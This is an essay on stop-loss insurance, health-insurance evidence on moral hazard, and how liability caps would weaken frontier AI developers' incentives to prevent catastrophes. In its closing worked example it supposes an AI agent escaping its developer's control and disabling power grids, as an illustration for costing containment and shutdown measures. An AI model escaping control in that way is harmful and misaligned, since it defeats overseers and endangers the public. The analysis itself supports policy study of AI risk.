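# Stop-loss insurance, liability caps and AI developers' incentives to prevent the largest harms

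## How stop-loss cover and liability caps divide a loss

Under stop-loss insurance, the insured person or firm bears costs up to a set amount, and the insurer pays the rest. Almost every American worker with health cover through an employer has a version of this arrangement, because the policy limits what the worker can pay in a year. Many employers also buy stop-loss insurance to protect the funds they use to pay their staff's medical bills.

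A liability cap divides a loss in a similar way. It is a legal limit on the damages a court can order a firm to pay for an event, and someone else bears any harm above it. Legislators, campaigners and insurers now disagree about whether a cap should protect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if one of their systems causes a catastrophe. A cap gives a developer and its investors a worst case they can plan for, but it also reduces the developer's financial incentive to prevent accidents whose harm would exceed the cap.

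### A health policy with a yearly maximum

Health insurers divide a patient's bills using three numbers, which the US government defines in its *Glossary of Health Coverage and Medical Terms*. The deductible is the amount the patient pays before the insurer pays anything. Coinsurance is the percentage of further bills that the patient pays. The out-of-pocket limit is the most the patient pays in a year, and the insurer usually pays all covered bills beyond it. The premium is the price of the policy, which the buyer owes whether or not anyone falls ill.

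Suppose a health insurance policy has a $2,000 deductible, 20% coinsurance and an $8,000 yearly maximum on what the patient pays. The patient pays the first $2,000 of bills in full, then 20% of further bills until those payments reach the remaining $6,000. That takes another $30,000 of bills, for a total of $32,000 in the year. This total is the policy's stop-loss limit, the amount of loss beyond which the insurer pays everything.

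On a $100,000 hospital bill, the patient pays $8,000 and the insurer pays $92,000. The insurer's share is $24,000 of the first $32,000 and all of the remaining $68,000. That $68,000 is the excess loss, the part of a loss above a stop-loss limit or liability cap.

| Bills in the year | Patient pays | Insurer pays | Patient's share of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 100% |
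| $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 20% |
| $32,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | 0% |
| $100,000 | $8,000 | $92,000 | 0% |
| $1,000,000 | $8,000 | $992,000 | 0% |

The last column matters most for incentives. Patients with $40,000 and $1 million in bills have paid the same amount, and neither saves any money by declining another scan.

The example is close to what American workers have. According to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), which covers 1,937 firms, the average deductible for one person is $1,955 in plans that have a general deductible, and average coinsurance for a doctor's visit or a hospital stay is about 20%. An $8,000 maximum is fairly high, since only 24% of workers whose plans have a maximum face one above $6,000, and 14% have one of $2,000 or less. Federal rules cap the maximum for an individual at $10,600 in 2026, and the government's page on the *Out-of-pocket maximum/limit*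 gives a cap of $12,000 for plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces in 2027.

That page also lists costs that do not count towards the limit: premiums, services the plan does not cover, care from providers outside the plan's network, and charges above the price the plan allows. There is no limit on how much a patient can spend on these. A stop-loss limit protects only against a defined kind of loss, so whoever writes the definition decides how much protection it gives.

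### Stop-loss cover bought by an employer

Many American employers pay their staff's medical bills from their own funds instead of buying ordinary health insurance, and typically hire an insurer or administrator to run the plan. This is known as self-funding. According to KFF, 71% of workers with employer health cover are in self-funded plans. A self-funded employer bears the risk of its staff's medical costs, and that risk is large. Some therapies now cost more than $3.5 million, according to *Rate of Increase in Medical Stop-Loss Premiums Accelerates to Nearly 13%*, a summary of data from 225 plans by the benefits consultancy Segal. In Segal's claims data, people with $250,000 or more in yearly claims make up less than 0.4% of those covered but account for 22% of the cost.

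Employers respond by buying stop-loss cover of their own. KFF finds that 75% of workers in self-funded plans at firms with 200 or more staff are in plans that have it. The share is lower at firms with 5,000 or more workers, which can more easily absorb a few very large claims.

The key number in these policies is the attachment point, the loss at which a layer of insurance begins to pay. Suppose an employer buys cover with an attachment point of $300,000 per person, and one employee's treatment costs the plan $1.2 million. The employer bears the first $300,000 and the insurer reimburses the other $900,000. The insurer pays the employer, never the patient, as Thomson Reuters' *Is Stop-Loss Insurance Required for a Self-Insured Health Plan?* explains. Under the two policies together, if one illness results in $1,208,000 of bills, the patient pays $8,000, the employer $300,000 and the stop-loss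 insurer $900,000.

This is per-person cover, which the trade calls "specific". Aggregate cover applies to the whole group's claims for the year. The insurer Tokio Marine HCC offers a standard aggregate attachment point of 125% of expected claims, so an employer that expects $10 million of claims would bear up to $12.5 million. If a bad flu season and a run of ordinary operations push the total to $14 million, but no one person's claims exceed $300,000, the aggregate cover pays $1.5 million and the per-person cover pays nothing. In a quiet year with one $1.2 million patient, only the per-person cover pays. Some employers buy both to protect themselves against a single very large claim and against many moderate ones.

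Stop-loss policies often have a maximum payout as well as a threshold. The Utah Insurance Department's *Utah Stop-Loss (SL) Supplement Instructions* describe the insurer's duty to pay above the threshold as "subject to policy limits", and Tokio Marine HCC advertises a standard maximum of $1 million, with options up to $10 million. If the insurer will reimburse at most $1 million, an employer with a $3.5 million claim pays the first $300,000, is reimbursed for the next $1 million, and pays the last $2.2 million.

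### Moral hazard before and after a loss

Insurance changes how much the insured can lose, so it may change how they behave. Moral hazard is the drop in care, or rise in spending, that follows when someone else bears the cost.

Some moral hazard occurs before a loss, as reduced prevention. The owner of a fully insured bicycle buys a cheaper lock. The rest occurs after a loss, as higher spending. A patient who has reached the yearly out-of-pocket maximum accepts a more expensive treatment that works only slightly better. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance by insurers, academics and AI researchers, covers only the first kind in its glossary, which defines moral hazard as greater risk-taking by people who know they have insurance. In health insurance, the second kind gets more attention, and how strongly patients respond is an empirical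 question.

Deductibles and coinsurance are the usual ways to preserve the insured's incentive to prevent losses, because they leave the insured with a stake in each loss. They work for small and medium-sized losses, but a stop-loss limit removes that stake when losses are largest.

Illness hurts even when treatment is free, so a patient with complete cover still has good reason to avoid a heart attack. This limits the first kind of moral hazard among patients, but firms mostly lack such a safeguard. When a company's product injures strangers, the company bears the cost mainly through damages, lost customers and regulators' penalties. A ceiling on damages therefore weakens one of the firm's main incentives to prevent harm. Once damages are certain to exceed the ceiling, spending more to contain an accident that is still spreading does not reduce the damages the firm pays, although it may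 have other reasons to contain it.

### When a firm owes damages, and how much

A firm may be liable for harm under negligence, which makes it pay only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, or under strict liability, which makes it pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Suppose a developer tests a model as thoroughly as the best of its competitors and releases it, and the model then disables a power grid through a fault that nobody had thought to look for. A court applying negligence might well find that the developer had been careful enough and owed nothing, while strict liability would make it pay.

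The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would apply the strict rule to catastrophic harm from AI. The bill compares frontier AI with activities that the law already treats as abnormally dangerous, whose operators are liable regardless of fault, defect or compliance with industry practice.

A liability cap limits only the amount owed, so legislators can combine it with either rule. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive developer liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. "Exclusive" means that the law directs all claims for that harm to one party and shields the others in the supply chain.

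A safe harbour goes further than a cap because it protects a firm from lawsuits altogether if the firm meets stated conditions. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill.

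Firms buy liability insurance against the damages they may owe, and it works in nearly the reverse way to a stop-loss arrangement. The insurer pays up to a policy limit, and the insured firm bears any loss beyond it. Consider a firm with a $1 million deductible and $10 million of cover above it that loses a $40 million lawsuit. The firm pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the firm pays the remaining $29 million. Unlike a patient who has reached a yearly maximum and pays nothing more, the firm pays every dollar above its policy limit, so it keeps a strong reason to prevent the largest harms even though it has insurance.

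That holds only if the firm can pay the $29 million. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance are too small to pay the full damages a court could award. A developer with $3 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance can pay at most $3.5 billion, so bankruptcy limits what it pays even without a legal cap. A legal cap of $10 billion would change very little for such a firm, but a cap of $1 billion would cut the most it could pay from $3.5 billion to $1 billion.

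### A $1 billion cap on a $50 billion accident

Suppose the law caps a developer's liability at $1 billion and one of its systems causes an accident that costs $50 billion. The developer pays $1 billion, or 2% of the harm, leaving an excess loss of $49 billion. It would have paid the same for an accident that cost $5 billion or $500 billion.

Both figures also appear in current debates. Trout and colleagues use $50 billion as a rule of thumb for "societal-scale" risks, which they regard as almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. Tolomia reports that the Illinois bill counts property damage of at least $1 billion as a critical harm, and the one-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) uses the same amount as one test of catastrophic harm. In both proposals a special rule starts to apply at $1 billion, whereas in the example here the developer stops paying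 at that amount.

Capping a firm's liability doesn't reduce the damage, so someone still has to bear the $49 billion. That could be an insurer that has charged a premium for the risk, though it is hard to imagine insurers covering a loss this large today. Trout and colleagues think AI cover for businesses with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate on incident data, standards and testing. Insurers can pass part of a risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, or to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But these bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

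An industry pool is another candidate. Frontier developers could own a mutual insurer that covers them all, or a statute could spread the unpaid part of one developer's liability across the rest. The Price-Anderson Act uses a pool for part of the cost of an American nuclear accident. As Trout and colleagues describe it, conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes the third layer. If the first two layers were the same size for AI, they would cover about $13.5 billion of a $50 billion accident and leave about $36.5 billion. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each member's share of a comparable pool would be much bigger.

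Taxpayers would bear the excess if the government had promised to pay losses above a set amount, an arrangement called a backstop. They might bear it even without a promise, because governments rarely leave the public without relief after a disaster. Trout and colleagues call the state society's "*de facto* insurer of last resort" for this reason. They argue that a commitment made in advance at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as security requirements or a premium.

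If none of these arrangements exists, the victims bear the loss. Under a cap alone, people and businesses with $50 billion of injuries and damage would divide $1 billion between them. Their own health and property insurers would pay some of the rest. Those insurers can usually seek repayment from the party at fault, but they take over only the claims their customers had, so the cap would apply to them too.

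### The price of carrying the excess

Unlike a liability cap, stop-loss health cover transfers the excess loss to an insurer that charges a premium for it. Because the insurer's own money is at risk, it has a reason to study that loss and the power to set terms.

In Segal's data, the median monthly premium is $128.51 per participant for a policy that begins to pay at $250,000 per person, $52.52 at $500,000 and $18.82 at $1 million. Employers generally pay more to transfer more of the risk, though the threshold may not explain the whole gap, because plans with higher thresholds also tend to have more members. For groups that kept similar cover, premiums rose by an average of 12.7% in the 2026 data as very large claims became more common. Segal also lists a plan's claims history and its use of case management (the active coordination of expensive patients' care) among the factors that affect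 the price.

Thomson Reuters notes that stop-loss insurers may exclude particular people or services and may set yearly or lifetime maximums per person, which group health plans may not do. If an employer pays for something outside the written plan, the insurer doesn't have to reimburse the employer unless it approved the exception beforehand. An employer with stop-loss cover therefore passes on the cost of its largest claims but must accept the insurer's conditions on how those claims are handled.

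A bare liability cap creates no such party. The developer pays no premium for the $49 billion of protection, so there is no price to rise when its models become more dangerous or fall when its safeguards improve. The potential victims carry the risk, but most of them do not know before the accident that they will be victims, and they have no contract through which to demand testing or refuse cover. A legislature can create such a party by making the cap conditional on insurance, inspections or payments into a pool. Insurers or governments may still not use their power over developers well, since a right to set terms is of little use to an insurer that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

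### Caps in vendors' contracts

Most agreements between AI vendors and business customers already cap the vendor's total liability at twelve months of fees, according to the law firm Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $100,000 a year can recover at most $100,000, even if it loses hundreds of millions. The cap usually includes the vendor's indemnities, which are promises to cover the customer when others sue it.

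The customer bears any loss above a contractual cap and may have no insurance for it. The main developer of standard policy forms for American property and casualty insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies for 2026, and Honigman reports that several major insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use contracts with liability caps to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model.

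A contract binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a system that reads scans, the system misses tumours, and the injured patients win $20 million from the hospital. Under the contractual cap, the hospital can recover only $100,000 from the vendor. The patients never signed the vendor's terms, so the cap does not limit what they may claim from the vendor directly, though they would still have to show that the vendor was legally responsible. The "CLAIM Act", a bill announced in October 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties like these patients to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A statutory cap, by contrast, would limit what a court could award to the patients as well as to the hospital.

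## What stop-loss cover does to behaviour in health insurance

Economists have studied stop-loss limits in health insurance for more than sixty years, and in the 1970s the US government paid for a large randomised experiment on them. This research explains why buyers want full cover above a threshold and how that cover affects the behaviour of patients and insurers.

### Why full cover above a threshold is attractive

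The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that a deductible with full cover beyond it is often the best policy a risk-averse buyer can get for a given premium. Such a buyer prefers a certain sum of money to a gamble with the same average, and would insure against every medical bill if insurers charged only what they expected to pay in claims. But insurers also charge for administration, sales and the cost of holding capital, so the buyer has to choose which losses are worth insuring. In the 1958 figures that Arrow cites, expenses took 51.6% of premium income on individual policies and 9.5% on group policies.

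Suppose someone has a 5% chance of an illness that costs $10,000 and a 5% chance of one that costs $50,000. An insurer will sell any policy at 20% above its expected payout. One policy pays 80% of every bill. Its expected payout is $2,400, so the premium is $2,880, and the buyer pays $2,000 towards the cheaper illness or $10,000 towards the more expensive one. Another policy pays everything above a $6,000 deductible. Its expected payout and premium are the same, but the buyer pays $6,000 for either illness. The buyer's average cost is the same under both policies, so a risk-averse person will choose the one with the deductible, which avoids the possible $10,000 bill.

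Arrow's proof generalises this swap. Let *W* be the buyer's initial wealth, *P* the premium, *X* the loss and *I(X)* the amount the insurer pays for that loss. The buyer's final wealth is

*Y(X) = W − P − X + I(X)*

Suppose a policy pays something for one loss but leaves the buyer poorer after a second loss than after the first. The insurer could pay slightly less for the first and slightly more for the second, keeping the expected payout and the premium the same. The buyer would gain, because an extra dollar matters more to a risk-averse person when they are poorer. The best policy leaves no room for such improvements, so it pays nothing if the buyer's wealth stays above some minimum, and otherwise pays exactly enough to bring it back to that minimum. This is a deductible with full cover beyond it.

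Arrow's result that full cover above a threshold is best assumes a risk-neutral insurer. Arrow thinks this is roughly right when an insurer pools many independent medical risks, because its total claims are fairly predictable. If the insurer is risk-averse too, and has no costs other than claims, a second proof in the same article shows that the buyer and insurer should share every additional dollar of loss. An insurer that might have to pay for a single $50 billion AI accident is closer to this second case, so the result supports full cover less strongly for AI catastrophes than for hospital bills.

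The proof also assumes that the loss is pure chance, but Arrow points out that the cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how much treatment that doctor is willing to provide. Insurance can increase both the amount of care and its price, because patients and doctors have less reason to look for a cheaper hospital.

### The RAND Health Insurance Experiment

Suppose a hospital offers a $1,000 scan to a patient who has passed their stop-loss limit, and the scan is worth only $150 to the patient. They would decline it if they had to pay, but will probably accept it because it is free to them. The other $850 is wasted, and everyone in the insurance pool pays for it through higher premiums.

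It is hard to measure how much of this happens by comparing people with and without generous insurance. Sicker people tend to choose more generous policies, so a simple comparison could make it look as if good insurance caused both high spending and bad health (Gruber, 2006). The federal government therefore funded the research organisation RAND to run the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. From 1974, RAND enrolled about 2,000 families, with 5,800 members, in six parts of the United States and randomly assigned them to insurance plans. Some families received free care, while others paid a percentage of their bills, as high as 95% in one plan.

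Every plan that charged patients also capped what a family paid each year at 5%, 10% or 15% of its income, and never above $1,000. A family earning $12,000 with a 5% cap would pay no more than $600 a year. It would reach that limit after about $632 of bills on the 95% plan, and after $2,400 on a 25% plan. The 95% plan was therefore very close to the policy Arrow had recommended, a deductible followed by full cover.

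*Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) found that this type of catastrophic plan reduced spending by 31% compared with free care. It estimated a price elasticity of about −0.2, so a 10% rise in the price patients pay reduces their use of care by about 2%.

The effects on health were much smaller. *Does Free Care Improve Adults' Health?* (Brook, Ware and colleagues, 1983) found no significant benefit from free care for the average adult on most of its measures. But free care improved the eyesight of people with poor vision, and it lowered blood pressure among poorer people with hypertension by enough to reduce their estimated risk of an early death. Much of the extra care therefore had little measurable effect on health, but patients who had to pay also gave up some care that was valuable.

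The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the limit itself. Its researchers compared care that was free all year with care that became free once a family reached its spending limit. No group paid a share of every bill without a maximum, so the 31% figure does not show how much spending would fall if insurers removed the limit.

### Whether patients look ahead to the limit

The yearly maximum also makes it hard to say what price a family in the experiment faced. Suppose an insurer pays everything above a deductible, and a patient has a 90% chance of passing that deductible by December. In February the patient pays $100 for a doctor's visit. If later bills take them past the deductible, their total for the year is the same as it would have been without the visit. The visit adds $100 to their costs only in the other 10% of cases, so its expected cost is $10.

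More generally, if a patient pays a fraction *c* of each bill below the limit and has a probability *p* of passing it, the expected cost of one more dollar of care is about

*c × (1 − p)*

Kleef points out in *Shifted deductibles for high risks* that *p* equals 1 for someone whose planned treatment costs more than the remaining deductible. A patient with a chronic disease may be in this position on 1 January. If they look ahead, the deductible gives them no reason to economise all year. Kleef's remedy is to start the deductible at a higher level of spending for such patients. For example, a patient who is sure to need $5,000 of treatment might pay nothing for the first $5,000 and then pay the next $1,000 in full, so that their choices still affect what they pay.

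Keeler, Newhouse and Phelps (1977) modelled patients who look ahead in this way, so that the price they perceive falls as they near the end of the deductible. In the model, raising the deductible beyond a certain size exposes patients to more risk without reducing their demand for care. They also warned that relating a year's spending to the terms of a policy with a deductible gives biased estimates, and recommended studying each episode of illness separately. In the RAND experiment, for example, a family on the 95% plan that expected to pass its maximum faced a true price close to zero. A researcher who assumed the price was 95% would underestimate the family's sensitivity to price.

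Later, in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2015) tested whether real patients look ahead, using the fact that most deductibles reset in January. Someone who joins a plan in October pays the same for a first appointment as someone who joined in January, but has much less time to pass the deductible. People who joined earlier in the year used more care in their first months, which suggests they were partly responding to the price they expected to face later.

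In *What Does a Deductible Do?*, Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues found that the current price mattered much more than the price people could expect to face at the end of the year. They studied a large firm that moved all its employees from free care to a high-deductible plan, which cut total spending by between 11.8% and 13.8%. Employees spent 42% less while they were still under the deductible, even allowing for the end-of-year price each could expect. The sickest half of employees accounted for 49% of the savings, although many of them were likely to pass the deductible and so had little to gain by cutting back. Employees didn't learn to look ahead in the second year either.

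These results are compatible. Patients seem to look ahead a little but respond mainly to what they have to pay today, so a stop-loss limit changes their behaviour most after they reach it. Some of the extra care they use then is care they would otherwise have bought later. *Intertemporal Substitution in Health Care Demand* (Lin and Sacks, 2016) reanalysed the RAND data and found that passing the yearly maximum had a larger effect on spending than having free care all the time. A family that has passed its maximum knows that care will cost money again in the new year, so it has a reason to bring forward a knee operation or a set of tests.

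A company deciding how much to spend on safety is likely to look further ahead than these patients did. It employs lawyers and accountants who can estimate its largest possible liability, and it makes many of its safety decisions long before any accident. A liability cap could therefore affect its behaviour from the day the law takes effect, although the health studies can't show how strongly.

### Medicare's protection for drug insurers

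The history of Medicare Part D suggests that insurers respond to stop-loss cover too. Medicare is the US government's health programme for older people and some people with disabilities, and Part D covers prescription drugs. Private insurers run the drug plans with a government subsidy. Part of that subsidy, which Medicare calls "reinsurance", used to work like stop-loss cover for the insurers. Once a patient had spent a certain amount in a year, Medicare paid 80% of any further drug costs, the insurer paid 15% and the patient paid 5%.

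The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, had long argued that this arrangement weakened insurers' incentives to control costs. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare prescription drug program (Part D)* (2026), insurers' share of the cost of basic benefits fell from 75% in 2007 to less than 30% in 2023, while the share covered by Medicare's reinsurance grew from about a quarter to more than 70%.

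If paying pharmacists $2,000 to review prescriptions would save $10,000 on drugs above the threshold, an insurer that bears 15% of those costs would save $1,500 and lose $500 overall. An insurer that bears 60% would save $6,000 and gain $4,000 overall. Under a true stop-loss limit, the insurer would save nothing. In the early years of Part D, plans with unusually high reinsurance payments, given their members' health, also made less use of controls on expensive drugs, which fits this account. But this is only a correlation, and weak controls would have raised reinsurance payments whatever the insurers' reasons for them.

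Congress changed the arrangement in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The table shows who pays for drugs above the threshold under the standard design.

| Year and type of drug | Medicare | Insurer | Patient | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all drugs | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 2024, all drugs | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| From 2025, brand-name drugs | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| From 2025, generic drugs | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

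Medicare also pays 40% for brand-name drugs whose prices it has negotiated, because their manufacturers don't have to contribute. Patients now have a full stop-loss limit, set at $2,100 of their own spending in 2026. Someone on the standard plan reaches it after about $6,555 worth of drugs.

Congress therefore strengthened the protection for patients while removing most of the protection for their insurers. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the first change encourages patients to use more drugs and the second encourages insurers to restrict them.

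### How drug insurers responded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers raised their prices first. Their annual bids to Medicare state what they would charge to provide the basic benefits. The average bid rose by almost 180% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, to $239 per member per month. MedPAC estimates that 82% of the 2025 increase came from the change in who pays, so most of it was not new spending. In 2026, however, 72% of the increase came from insurers expecting drug spending to rise.

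Actuaries told MedPAC that claims in early 2025 had been higher than insurers expected, particularly for brand-name and specialty drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs that treat diabetes and obesity. They thought this was partly because, when a plan offers better benefits than the standard ones, the value of the extra benefits now counts towards the patient's spending limit. One analysis that MedPAC cites found that patients without low-income subsidies reached the $2,000 limit in 2025 after spending about $1,200 on average. More patients can therefore get free drugs for part of the year. Some of the extra spending may be moral hazard, and some may come from patients who had previously gone without drugs they needed.

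Insurers also charged patients more below the limit. *Changes in Medicare Part D Plan Designs After the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025) reports that the average drug deductible rose from $66 in 2024 to $228 in 2025 in Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers usually provide medical and drug cover together. The share of these plans' members who paid a percentage of the price for preferred brand-name drugs, instead of a fixed fee, was at most 2.5% from 2019 to 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. The paper also covers plans that offer only drug cover. Those plans had been moving in this direction for years, so the new law can't explain all of the increase there.

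Anderson, McEnany and colleagues (2026), in *Inflation Reduction Act changes to Part D plan design*, dealt with this problem by comparing plans in 2025 with what earlier trends would have predicted. Average deductibles were about $118 higher than predicted in Medicare Advantage and $89 higher in stand-alone plans. But they found no change in the use of prior authorisation, where a doctor needs the insurer's approval before it will pay, or step therapy, where a patient has to try a cheaper drug first. This is a little surprising, because insurers can no longer charge patients above the limit, and these rules are among the few ways they have left to control spending on the most expensive patients.

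Insurers did restrict which drugs they covered. Zheng, Campbell and Patterson (*Changes in Medicare Part D coverage in competitive classes*, 2026) examined 59 brand-name drugs that compete with similar brands. Insurers can bargain for larger rebates on such drugs by threatening to drop them. Between 2024 and 2026, the average share of members whose plan covered a given drug fell from 47.4% to 35.6% in stand-alone plans and from 52.3% to 46.4% in Medicare Advantage. It hardly changed in commercial plans outside Medicare. Zheng, Campbell and Patterson work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new law from an older trend towards covering fewer drugs.

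Some insurers withdrew plans. The number of stand-alone plans fell from 709 in 2024 to 464 in 2025 and 360 in 2026, although it had been falling before the change. The government also introduced a temporary subsidy scheme to limit the disruption. Without it, the average premium for people who stayed in their stand-alone plan would have nearly doubled in 2025, according to GAO's *Medicare Part D* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. MedPAC reports that the scheme cost about $6 billion in its first year and also gave insurers more generous protection against losses that year. The government was therefore temporarily providing a new form of protection after removing most of an earlier one, and it might come under similar pressure if it tried to withdraw a backstop from AI developers.

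Insurers clearly changed their behaviour when they had to bear more of the largest costs, but the evidence so far is mostly about higher prices, higher deductibles and narrower coverage. None of these studies measures whether insurers have reduced wasteful spending above the threshold, which was the main purpose of making them pay more of it.

### How stop-loss insurers protect themselves

The insurers that sell stop-loss cover to employers have a similar problem. Once an employee's claims pass the attachment point, the employer has little immediate reason to question a hospital's bills, because the insurer will reimburse the employer for them. The insurer therefore usually asks the employer, before agreeing to the policy, to disclose any members who have had large claims, have been seriously ill or are waiting for costly treatment such as a transplant.

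The insurer can then set a higher attachment point for a particular person, which the trade calls a "laser". Suppose an employer has an attachment point of $300,000 per person, and one employee has haemophilia and needs $900,000 of treatment every year. Without a laser, the insurer would expect to pay $600,000 for this employee and would have to charge a matching premium. Instead, it renews the policy with a $1 million attachment point for that employee and keeps $300,000 for everyone else. The employer now pays the full $900,000. The employee's benefits stay the same, because the employer's health plan still has to pay for the treatment.

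A laser removes a predictable cost from the policy, so the insurer mainly covers unexpected ones. This limits the insurer's losses, but employers can lose their protection just when they know they will need it. Some insurers offer contracts that rule out new lasers at renewal and often limit premium increases, but they generally charge more for these contracts.

Most stop-loss policies last a year and cover only claims that fall within set dates, so the insurer can change its terms at each renewal. An employer that does nothing about a growing claim may then face a laser or a higher premium. It therefore has some reason to try to limit costs above the attachment point through good case management, even though the insurer pays those costs this year.

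### Restraints that a liability cap lacks

Most of the evidence from health insurance is about how much care people use once they are ill, whereas the main worry about a liability cap is that a firm will do less to prevent an accident. An elasticity of −0.2 for medical care therefore can't be used to predict how much less an AI developer would spend on safety.

Illness still brings patients discomfort and lost working time when treatment is free, as Arrow notes, so they also have a reason to avoid it. This restraint does not apply to a firm under a liability cap, because most of the injuries in an AI catastrophe would happen to people outside the firm.

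A patient who has passed the limit also can't order an operation alone, because a doctor has to recommend it and the insurer may have to approve it. Arrow describes the doctor as "a controlling agent on behalf of the insurance companies", though an imperfect one, since doctors may want to please their patients. A developer may not need anyone's approval to release a model after two weeks of testing instead of ten, and a liability cap doesn't by itself require anyone to review that decision.

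Insurers can also change their prices when costs rise. Drug insurers submit new bids every year, and stop-loss insurers reconsider each employer at renewal. Both have many claims to learn from. A liability cap on its own involves no premium. Even if a legislature required insurance, an insurer might have no comparable claims on which to base the premium, because catastrophic AI accidents would be very rare. The first accident could also be so large that raising the premium the following year would make little difference.

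## How a cap changes what a developer will spend on safety

Economists study accident prevention with a simple model in which a firm weighs the cost of safety measures against the damages it expects to pay. Unlike most of the health studies, the model covers decisions made before any harm occurs. We can use it to work out which safety measures a cap discourages and how high the cap must be before a firm will pay for them.

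### The firm's calculation

Let *x* be the amount a firm spends on safety in a year, *p(x)* the chance of an accident in that year, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. More spending lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes will choose *x* to minimise

*x + p(x) × L*

Society bears the same two costs as this firm, the money spent on safety and the expected harm, so the firm's cheapest choice is also the best one for society. The firm keeps spending on safety until one more dollar reduces the expected harm by only a dollar.

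Under a liability cap of *C*, the firm pays the smaller of *L* and *C* after an accident. It also can't pay more than it is worth, *W*. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x) × (the smallest of L, C and W)*

With a $1 billion cap, a firm that can pay that much has no more reason to prevent a $50 billion accident than a $1 billion one.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) works out how much care people and firms take when the most they can lose is *W*. Under strict liability, those with a larger *W* take more care, and those with a very small *W* take none.

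*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) treats liability caps and limited assets as the same problem, because both limit what the firm pays. In one respect Shavell's model fits a capped firm better than a poor one, because Shavell assumed that spending on safety does not reduce the money available for damages. That assumption is often wrong for a small company that pays for both out of the same account, but it holds for a wealthy company that owes $1 billion however much it has spent on safety.

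### Three safety measures

Suppose a developer sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a customer's computers, and faces two risks. Each year there is a 10% chance that a faulty update shuts down customers' systems and causes $100 million of harm, and a 0.5% chance that an agent escapes the developer's control, disables power grids and causes $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year from the faulty update and $250 million a year from the escaped agent. These numbers are invented to show how one firm's choices change with the rules.

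The developer can buy any of three measures. Measure A is more testing of updates, which halves the chance of the $100 million accident. Measure B is stronger containment, which halves the chance of the catastrophe. Measure D is an emergency shutdown system, which does not change the chance of the catastrophe but reduces its harm to $10 billion.

The table gives the yearly saving from each measure on its own, before subtracting its cost, under strict liability.

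| Measure | Yearly cost | Saving to society | Saving to a firm with a $1 billion cap | Saving to an uncapped firm worth $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more testing | $3 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| B: containment | $20 million | $125 million | $2.5 million | $75 million |
| D: shutdown system | $15 million | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |

The capped firm buys A. The $100 million accident is well below the cap, so the firm would pay for all of the harm and has the full incentive to prevent it.

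A firm whose liability is capped at $1 billion would not buy B. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe costs the firm an expected $5 million a year. B would halve that, saving the firm $2.5 million, which is much less than the $20 million B costs. Society would save $125 million, but $122.5 million of this is harm above the cap, which the firm does not pay for. An uncapped firm worth $30 billion would buy B, although even this firm counts only 60% of the harm, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

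Measure B costs $20 million and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, so the firm breaks even on it when the cap is $8 billion, because 0.25% of $8 billion is $20 million. A cap can therefore be far below the possible harm and still leave a firm willing to pay for a cheap and effective measure.

The less risk an improvement removes for its price, the higher the cap must be for a developer to buy it. Suppose the developer could repeat B, and each round cost $20 million and halved the remaining risk. The first round would save society $125 million a year, the second $62.5 million, the third about $31 million and the fourth about $16 million, so only the first three are worth buying. A firm would buy one round with a cap of $10 billion, two with a cap of $20 billion and all three with a cap of $40 billion, provided in the last case that the firm was worth at least $40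 billion. Raising the cap from $40 billion to $50 billion would not lead it to buy a fourth.

These choices depend on what the firm believes about the risk. If the uncapped firm worth $30 billion thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% instead of 0.5%, it would expect B to save it only $15 million and would not buy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that overconfidence is common in young industries with many venture-funded companies, and that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. Removing a cap would not correct either mistake. A firm that is especially averse to large losses, however, could spend more than the model predicts.

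### Measures that make a catastrophe smaller

D costs less than B and saves society more, but it is worth nothing to the firm with a $1 billion cap, which would owe $1 billion with or without it. D would also be worth nothing to the firm at any other cap up to $10 billion.

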